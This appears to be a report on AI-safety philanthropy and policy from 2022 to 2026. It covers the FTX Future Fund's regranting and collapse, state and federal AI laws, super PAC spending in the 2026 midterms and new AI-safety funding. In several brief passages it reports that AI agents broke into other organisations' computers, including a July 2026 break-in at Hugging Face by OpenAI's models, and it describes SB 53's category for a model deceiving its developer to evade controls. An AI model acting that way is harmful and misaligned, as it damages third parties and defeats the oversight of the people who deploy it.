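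Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) lists a team of four, including William MacAskill, who now argues for saving money until an intelligence explosion. The fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the 2017 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He knew Open Philanthropy's slower way of working, so the new fund's methods were a deliberate experiment.

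The main experiment was *regranting*, in which a funder gives other people budgets to award as they see fit. The Future Fund began with 21 part-time regrantors, who had budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars each. By April it had more than 100, some with as little as $100,000. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the treaty that bans biological weapons and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down an offer from a law firm.

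The Future Fund also held an open call, giving applicants three weeks to apply. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. By mid-June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments, roughly sixteen a week, worth about $132 million in total.

| How the fund found the project | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |
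| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

More than half the money went to projects that staff chose themselves, the most conventional of these methods. AI got $20 million, or 15 per cent, less than either biological risks or the effective altruism movement. The AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and $1.5 million for a mathematician at Cornell and his students. Another grant, of up to $250,000, let AI Impacts repeat its survey of AI researchers.

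One $1 million regrant funded three years of work by the Federation of American Scientists on AI policy and skilled immigration. The foundation with one project to fund could likewise decide quickly on a project that takes years. Doctoral scholarships, for example, would take just as long to produce results even if the trustees approved them in three days.

#### The fund's own verdict

By June the Future Fund was most enthusiastic about regranting. Most of the regrants were for projects the fund would not otherwise have known about, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' own time. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, even without deferring much to the regrantor.

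They were less happy with the open call. They had hoped that technology entrepreneurs from outside the field would start new projects, but most of the promising applications came from people already working in it. Three weeks is a short time for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation, so the result may be weak evidence of how many founders a slower call would have attracted.

There were also signs that money was no longer the main constraint, because the field's budget had grown much faster than its ability to use it. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regranting, but by mid-June regrantors had used less than a third of it, and more than half of them had made no grants.

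### The collapse

The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Bankman-Fried had been using FTX customers' deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Grantees still waiting for promised money lost funds they had planned to spend. The people managing FTX's bankruptcy also wanted back the grants already paid, to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. American bankruptcy law lets those managing a bankruptcy recover what a company gave away in the two years before it failed if the company was already insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A charitable gift fits that description even when the charity is honest. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its payments fell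 within the two years.

In the largest settlement reported here, Effective Ventures' British and American charities paid back $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (*EV updates*). Effective Ventures was the legal home of several groups, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million, according to a regulator's report quoted under *habryka's quick takes*, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money.

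Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that FTX's new managers asked the court for a subpoena in October 2023, after the centre had turned down an earlier request.

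In May 2024 FTX sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. FTX wanted to recover $5 million that it said had helped to buy the venue, a former hotel (Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*). PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the suit as a claim for fraudulent transfer, the legal term for this kind of recovery. Lightcone said it had received about $4 million and had spent or committed almost all of it before FTX failed.

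### Haste and dependence

There is much stronger evidence that the Future Fund's grantees relied too heavily on a single volatile fortune than that the fund gave money away too quickly. People often treat these two lessons as one.

Grants that staff chose in the ordinary way were as exposed as those decided quickly, because the money came from the same source. Quick decisions therefore don't explain the damage. Staff chose the $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own. Anyone still waiting for money from the fund in November was in the same position however long the decision had taken. Effective Ventures had to return the money it received in 2022, no matter how carefully anyone had assessed its projects.

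The Center for AI Safety took millions from FTX in 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million in the month FTX collapsed. In May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. Having a second funder seems to have mattered more to the centre than how quickly FTX gave it money.

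Depending on a slow and solvent funder can be dangerous too. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone's account of losing two of its three biggest funders, FTX and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy stopped supporting Lightcone even though, according to Lightcone, most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Pollock guesses that Moskovitz wanted to protect his reputation after FTX collapsed.

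#### What can still count against speed

Nobody knows how good the regrants were. The fund planned a systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but the fund collapsed before publishing one, so the only evidence is the staff's opinion after less than four months. A few of the grants may have been wasteful in ways a slower process would have caught.

More care would also have helped with conflicts of interest. Fortune reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million, and that both Beckstead and MacAskill were listed as advisers to Longview. But the fund's own staff made the Longview grant, which was one of its largest, so the problem was poor governance at the top rather than letting regrantors decide within 72 hours.

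Rapid growth probably made FTX's collapse worse. People had left jobs and organisations had planned larger budgets because of a fortune only a few years old. Open Philanthropy's five-year commitment to CSET encouraged the same kind of expansion, but Open Philanthropy had the money to pay for it.

The fund was not spending quickly by the standard of Cook and Corlouer's model. Their figures imply that Bankman-Fried was supposedly worth at least $16 billion. The $132 million committed by June was less than 1 per cent of that, and even the $1 billion upper target would have been about 6 per cent. The money wasn't his to give, and FTX's managers would have tried to recover anything more he gave, so hindsight doesn't show that he should have given more while he could.

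#### Whether anyone could have known

Grantees had little chance of discovering the fraud, which large professional investors had missed. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about it. But Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. Even without suspecting him of a crime, a charity could have seen that one person's cryptocurrency fortune might disappear.

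Moskovitz's wealth was volatile too. Shares in Meta, Facebook's owner, fell by nearly two thirds in 2022. In November of that year Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the areas it had shared with the Future Fund, but invited applications from people whose FTX grants had failed. The field therefore lost one of its two large donors and became less certain of funding from the other in the same month. Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy could keep the promises it had already made.

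### What organisations changed afterwards

Effective Ventures began checking its donors more rigorously, hired more in-house lawyers and changed how its two charities worked together. It also decided to spin off 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and its other projects as separate legal entities over one to two years. Sharing legal entities had made it easier to start new projects, but it also meant that a claim over one project's money could threaten all of them. Separation limits that risk, but it doesn't give the projects different donors, so a funder that leaves the field can still hurt all of them at once.

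Reserves seem to have changed less. In late 2024, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* reported that Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $3 million for the next year and had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending. Its situation was unusual because of the lawsuit and the loss of Open Philanthropy's funding, but a group in that position can't plan one year ahead, let alone ten.

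A reserve would also have been less useful in 2022 than in an ordinary year. FTX's bankruptcy managers could most easily recover grant money that had been saved, so only savings from other donors were safe. In ordinary years, when a funder loses interest or its shares fall, a reserve from any source gives grantees time to look for another funder.

Lightcone tried to replace its large funders with many small ones. This takes a lot of work, since raising $3 million in gifts of $1,000 requires 3,000 donors. A year later, Lightcone was still asking for donations. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that large funders had cut back for political reasons and that individual donors mattered more because they were free of such pressure. CSET was in a safer position but had not diversified much either, as Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly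 all of the more than $100 million CSET expected to have by 2025.

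## AI policy made in a period of high attention, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led voters and heads of government to follow AI closely, and politicians spent the next four years responding. The table lists the main measures and their status in December 2026.

| Measure | Date | Legal basis | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Presidential order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
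| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | Declaration without legal force | Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi put less emphasis on safety |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Ministers' decision | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Office within the Commerce Department | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
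| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | State law | Colorado replaced it in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | EU law | In force, but with some main duties postponed in 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | State bill | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | State law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | State law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
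| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of state proposals as the California and New York measures. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues reported that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills to make AI developers publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits.

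### Orders, summits and institutes

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office, and neither president needed Congress's agreement.

The summits lasted longer but changed their subject. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI. The hosts of later meetings dropped "safety" from the title, and in Paris in February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement. Bletchley's most lasting result was probably the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned there. Nearly 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first full edition, and legislative staff in California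 were citing it within months.

The two institutes survived changes of government by taking new names and more politically acceptable purposes, and both kept testing AI models. Neither had a law of its own to protect it, so they seem to have survived because the new ministers found their staff useful. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding, from older American records, that governments replaced organisations far more readily than they abolished them.

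The EU AI Act shows the value of starting early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring. When attention rose, negotiators could add rules for general-purpose models to the existing bill. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the older part of the law, moving the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Companies that had spent 2025 preparing for the original dates might reasonably doubt that the new ones will hold.

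### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills, and both were meant to make developers of the most capable models guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first on 29 September 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later. The comparison below comes mostly from *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

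| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that use more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, including a way to shut the model down | The developer writes, publishes and follows its own |
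| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Illegal to release | No ban |
| Outside audits | Required | None |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check what certain customers are doing | No duties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks |
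| Public computing cluster for researchers | Planned | Planned |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | $1 million |

The largest fine for a first offence involving a model that used $100 million of computing is $1 million under SB 53, whereas it would have been $10 million under SB 1047.

#### Why the second bill passed

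In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted a law based more firmly on evidence.

SB 53 does not address the first objection. It still relies on the amount of computing used in training, and its revenue test applies the strictest duties to even fewer companies. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. Newsom signed it anyway. The more obvious change from the first bill is that SB 53 requires much less of AI companies, though the evidence gathered between the two bills may also have persuaded him.

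The evidence came from a working group that Newsom requested in the month of the veto. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June. Nine months is fast for such a report, and they managed it partly because Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment already employed people who had studied the subject for years. Helen Toner of the Georgetown centre reviewed the draft, as did Bengio, who fears AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts it.

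Wiener started the new bill in early 2025, before the group had finished, with two of the least disputed parts of the old one, the protection for whistleblowers and the computing cluster. After the report came out, he announced that he was "expanding my AI bill into a broader effort", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Much like Kingdon's patient advocates, he already had a pending bill to put the recommendations into, and the legislature passed it in September.

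The organisations behind the bill also kept going after the veto. That day, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action went on to sponsor SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. If their donors had funded only the SB 1047 campaign, Wiener would have had to find new allies for SB 53.

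#### Which ideas they reused

Several parts of SB 53 are older than either bill. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations comes from Biden's 2023 order and now has legal force in California, even though the order has been revoked. The published safety plan resembles those that 16 AI companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended publishing such information, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of incidents from both developers and the public.

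The legislature didn't follow all of the report's advice. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as the number of employees, because they may miss important companies. A revenue threshold has the same weakness, since a new company with a dangerous model and few customers would have only the lighter duties.

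Other states then copied the design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring a bill then before New York's governor, which became the RAISE Act. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill with SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

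#### What the late amendments cost

Late amendments weakened SB 53. The changes, made on 5 September 2025, removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department must review the law and advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, but nobody has to act on its advice.

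One amendment narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Within a year, this made it unclear whether the law covered the incident that did most to alarm the public about AI, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Nobody was hurt, and no one has reported damage anywhere near the billion dollars that counts as catastrophic, so three of the law's four categories seem not to apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack met that description.

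Dropping the Board of Frontier Models may prove the larger loss over ten years, because the board would have employed specialists and given graduates of a doctoral programme somewhere to work. AI companies now send reports to California's emergency services office, whose staff mostly deal with earthquakes and fires and would have to learn about AI. New York's final law did create a small office for this work, inside the state's financial regulator.

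### Whether laws last longer

Most of the table supports the view that laws and staffed bodies outlast orders and promises. The main exception is Colorado, whose 2024 law required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by automated decisions. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements.

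California's SB 53 may have lasted because few companies found it worth fighting, rather than because it is a statute. It requires fairly little of a few companies, while Colorado's law required a lot of many. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. If this explanation is right, advocates face a choice between a strong law that opponents will keep attacking and a weak one that stays in place and can be strengthened later.

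The federal government has also been trying to override state AI laws, so far without passing a law of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though it can put pressure on one, as happened in Colorado. A year after the order, the task force had not won a ruling that voids a state AI law.

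Three years is also a short time to judge from. The RAISE Act hasn't taken effect yet, and nobody has seen how California's law fares under a hostile governor. The record so far justifies some preference for laws over executive orders. It also gives funders good reason to value the ideas and people behind a measure even when the measure fails, since Biden's threshold survived the executive order that introduced it and the sponsors of SB 1047 remained active after the bill was vetoed.

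### The second rise in attention

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. The attack on Hugging Face was the best known. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that the industry should pace itself.

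Congress had a proposal ready. In June, Roll Call reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold and stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. But the proposal lacked political support from the White House. Trump wanted no new regulation, and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

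The result was a one-page accord. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to hire outside auditors and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement.

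A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also "will aim to" hold the first board reviews by the end of January.

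The accord therefore includes the outside audits that California's legislators dropped, but nobody can make a company carry them out. SB 53 could make them binding in California, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety plan it publishes. A company that wrote the accord's audits into its plan would be legally bound to do them there. It could later remove them, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Persuading six companies to add a paragraph to their plans might be one of the less expensive things an advocacy group could do in 2027.

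### Election spending

Election campaigns are the clearest case of spending with quick results. A donor who gives in spring knows by November whether the candidate won. Most of the money in 2026 went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates' campaigns.

The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation that overrides state laws, launched in August 2025. Its largest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, followed a few months later with money from Amodei and others. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, but Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the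 nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

Estimates of total spending differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 races for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The two groups' higher combined figure probably includes overheads and state races, such as the election for governor of Florida, on which Leading the Future spent $2 million.

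Public First spent more in one election than the $55 million that Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to start the Georgetown centre and run it for five years.

#### The Bores race

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and held broadly similar views on AI.

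Both networks suffered setbacks. Public First lost its most expensive race. Leading the Future defeated its target but lost support from two large donors. Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway said he would not give again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

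After the primary, both networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

#### Gifts from laboratory staff

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to campaigns. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026). Donors gave about $12,500 each on average, which implies roughly 70 people. OpenAI staff had given more than $300,000. Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco.

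These direct gifts are tiny next to super PAC spending, but a campaign can spend them as it likes, for instance on staff. By law, each person can give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, so a candidate needs many donors to raise much this way. Transformer suggests that such giving may last longer and annoy voters less than super PAC advertising. That is plausible, but Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose staff gave to Bores.

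The OpenAI employees who donated the most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, while their boss, Brockman, was paying to defeat him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*).

#### Whether the money won seats

Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress, and ten won. The winners include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado has since replaced that law, but Rutinel will now be able to argue for something similar nationally. A House term lasts two years, but members often keep their seats for decades, so winning a seat can advance a long-term plan.

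Valerie Foushee's narrow primary win in North Carolina, with more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee, is perhaps the best evidence that the money mattered. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez in California and over $1 million against Aaron Flint in Montana. Both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

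Leading the Future had the better record, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected, but it had mostly chosen safe seats. In its biggest competitive race, a committee linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats were doing well almost everywhere, so it is hard to credit either network with many of the results.

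Helping a candidate win a seat also doesn't guarantee donors that candidate's vote. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, now wants federal guardrails. Voters probably influenced these positions more than donors did. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Earlier polls had suggested that few voters ranked AI among their top issues (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Because the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, the 56 per cent would have included people who were mainly worried about their electricity bills.

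#### Whether it made AI safety partisan

Before 2026, concern about AI did not divide clearly along party lines. All but one of the U.S. senators voting rejected the ban on state AI laws, and SB 53 first passed California's Senate by 37 votes to 0. But there were signs of a partisan split by the bill's final vote, which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records as 29 to 8 in a chamber with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans.

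The midterms widened the partisan divide over AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country campaigning against the AI industry and winning. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. That probably leaves Public First with fewer Republican allies in Congress than it had hoped. Republicans who want to regulate AI may also worry about appearing to side with Democrats.

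Company money also makes it easier to accuse the candidates and rules it supports of serving private interests. When Public First supported Bores, his opponents accused him of serving billionaires. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies could use fears about safety to obtain rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic's links to Public First make that concern more believable, whatever the company's motives.

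Some evidence points the other way. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, and the bill failed. Four months later Fiefia won a primary against a sitting Republican senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican in Congress whom Public First supported, has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

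The spending probably wasn't the main cause of the split. Data centres, fears about jobs and Trump's closeness to AI executives would have given Democrats a popular issue even without it, and the networks largely stayed out of contested races that autumn. But election money does little to repair the split. In 1991 Senator Nunn's plan for Soviet weapons recovered partly because a Republican was willing to join him. Advocates who spend the next two years helping only Democrats may not have a Republican partner when they need one.

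### After the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must find four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

Trahan is nevertheless rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and may lose the support of Obernolte, the Republican who helped write it. The new version would override only state laws weaker than itself, so California and New York could keep stricter ones. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to develop better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December. Industry groups want one national standard, so they have little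 reason to support a law that leaves stricter state rules in place.

Other members are preparing for slower work. More than two dozen from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. If the caucus keeps its Republicans, its members could develop the kind of familiarity that let Carter draft a bill with Senate aides in a day.

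States can probably act sooner than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah. At a panel on 1 December, he opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For the foundation deciding whether to pay for a campaign, the several state legislatures meeting in early 2027 offer more chances to pass a bill than Congress does. Finding out which parts of the bill work would also cost much less in the states.

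## The philanthropic boom of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 donors committed more money to AI safety than ever before, and newspapers reported that sums a hundred times larger might follow. Donors had not transferred most of those larger sums by December. The table sorts the main figures by how firm they are. They come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a report on Anthropic's flotation by the Utah news site KSL, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* and Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). The figure for Anthropic's fund is 5 per cent of the company's value at its offer price.

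| Money | Amount | How firm it was in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety, security and field-building grants, 2024 | $168 million | Committed |
| The same, 2025 | $351 million | Committed |
| The same, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected for the full year |
| OpenAI Foundation's spending, 2026 | At least $1 billion | Planned |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Promised, at the offer price |
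| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Announced, subject to shareholders' approval |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | About $220 billion | Owned, but in a company with no public share price |
| Yearly giving from the new AI fortunes | $37 billion | Estimated |

### Coefficient Giving since 2024

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, doubled this part of its giving in 2025 and expects nearly to triple it in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Commitments often cover several years, so some of that money will reach grantees only in 2027 or later. The totals don't show how much of the growth went to AI policy.

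Most of the money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has been trying to change this. His *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025, at most about a fifth. An estimate mentioned earlier put donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion. If that estimate covers similar work, Coefficient Giving provides more than 60 per cent of the field's money. The MacArthur Foundation thought it provided about 45 per cent of the money for nuclear security.

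### Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined stake at about 10 per cent. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that stake. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied the Nunn-Lugar law, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

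Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give a lot. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company added three shares for every one that early employees donated, and that about half the staff take part in donation matching. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

In October Anthropic also announced a public benefit fund, to which it will commit 5 per cent of its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a conventional charity. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* adds that Anthropic had not explained how it would govern the fund or when payouts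 would begin.

Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This partly protects Anthropic from the charge that it is buying favourable rules, which critics had already made about its links to Public First. It also prevents the fund from paying for a campaign on a bill. The fund could presumably pay for doctoral scholarships, though the uses Anthropic has mentioned mostly concern AI's effects on jobs.

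Much of the employees' money will have a similar restriction. Many of them give through donor-advised funds, which give to charities. American charities may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. These rules favour research and training over campaigns, whatever the donors believe about timelines. Employees who want to influence a vote have to use other money, as some did in the midterms.

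The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. The $1 billion it planned to spend in 2026 is less than half a per cent of what Ransohoff thought its stake was worth. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the foundation had hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its health and life sciences grants. The foundation also funds "AI resilience", and Berger told Semafor that the two funders overlap in that area.

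Critics question the OpenAI Foundation's independence. One, quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, compared it with California's nonprofit health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s only after their charitable assets had gone to separately governed foundations. The OpenAI Foundation has no such separation from the company whose shares it holds.

### Ransohoff's estimate

Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth $220 billion, the Anthropic founders' pledge $90 billion and the employees' gifts $60 billion, a total of $370 billion. If the holders gave away 10 per cent a year, they would give $37 billion annually, about 6 per cent of what Americans already give to charity. If both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15 per cent a year, she thought annual giving would be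 closer to $100 billion.

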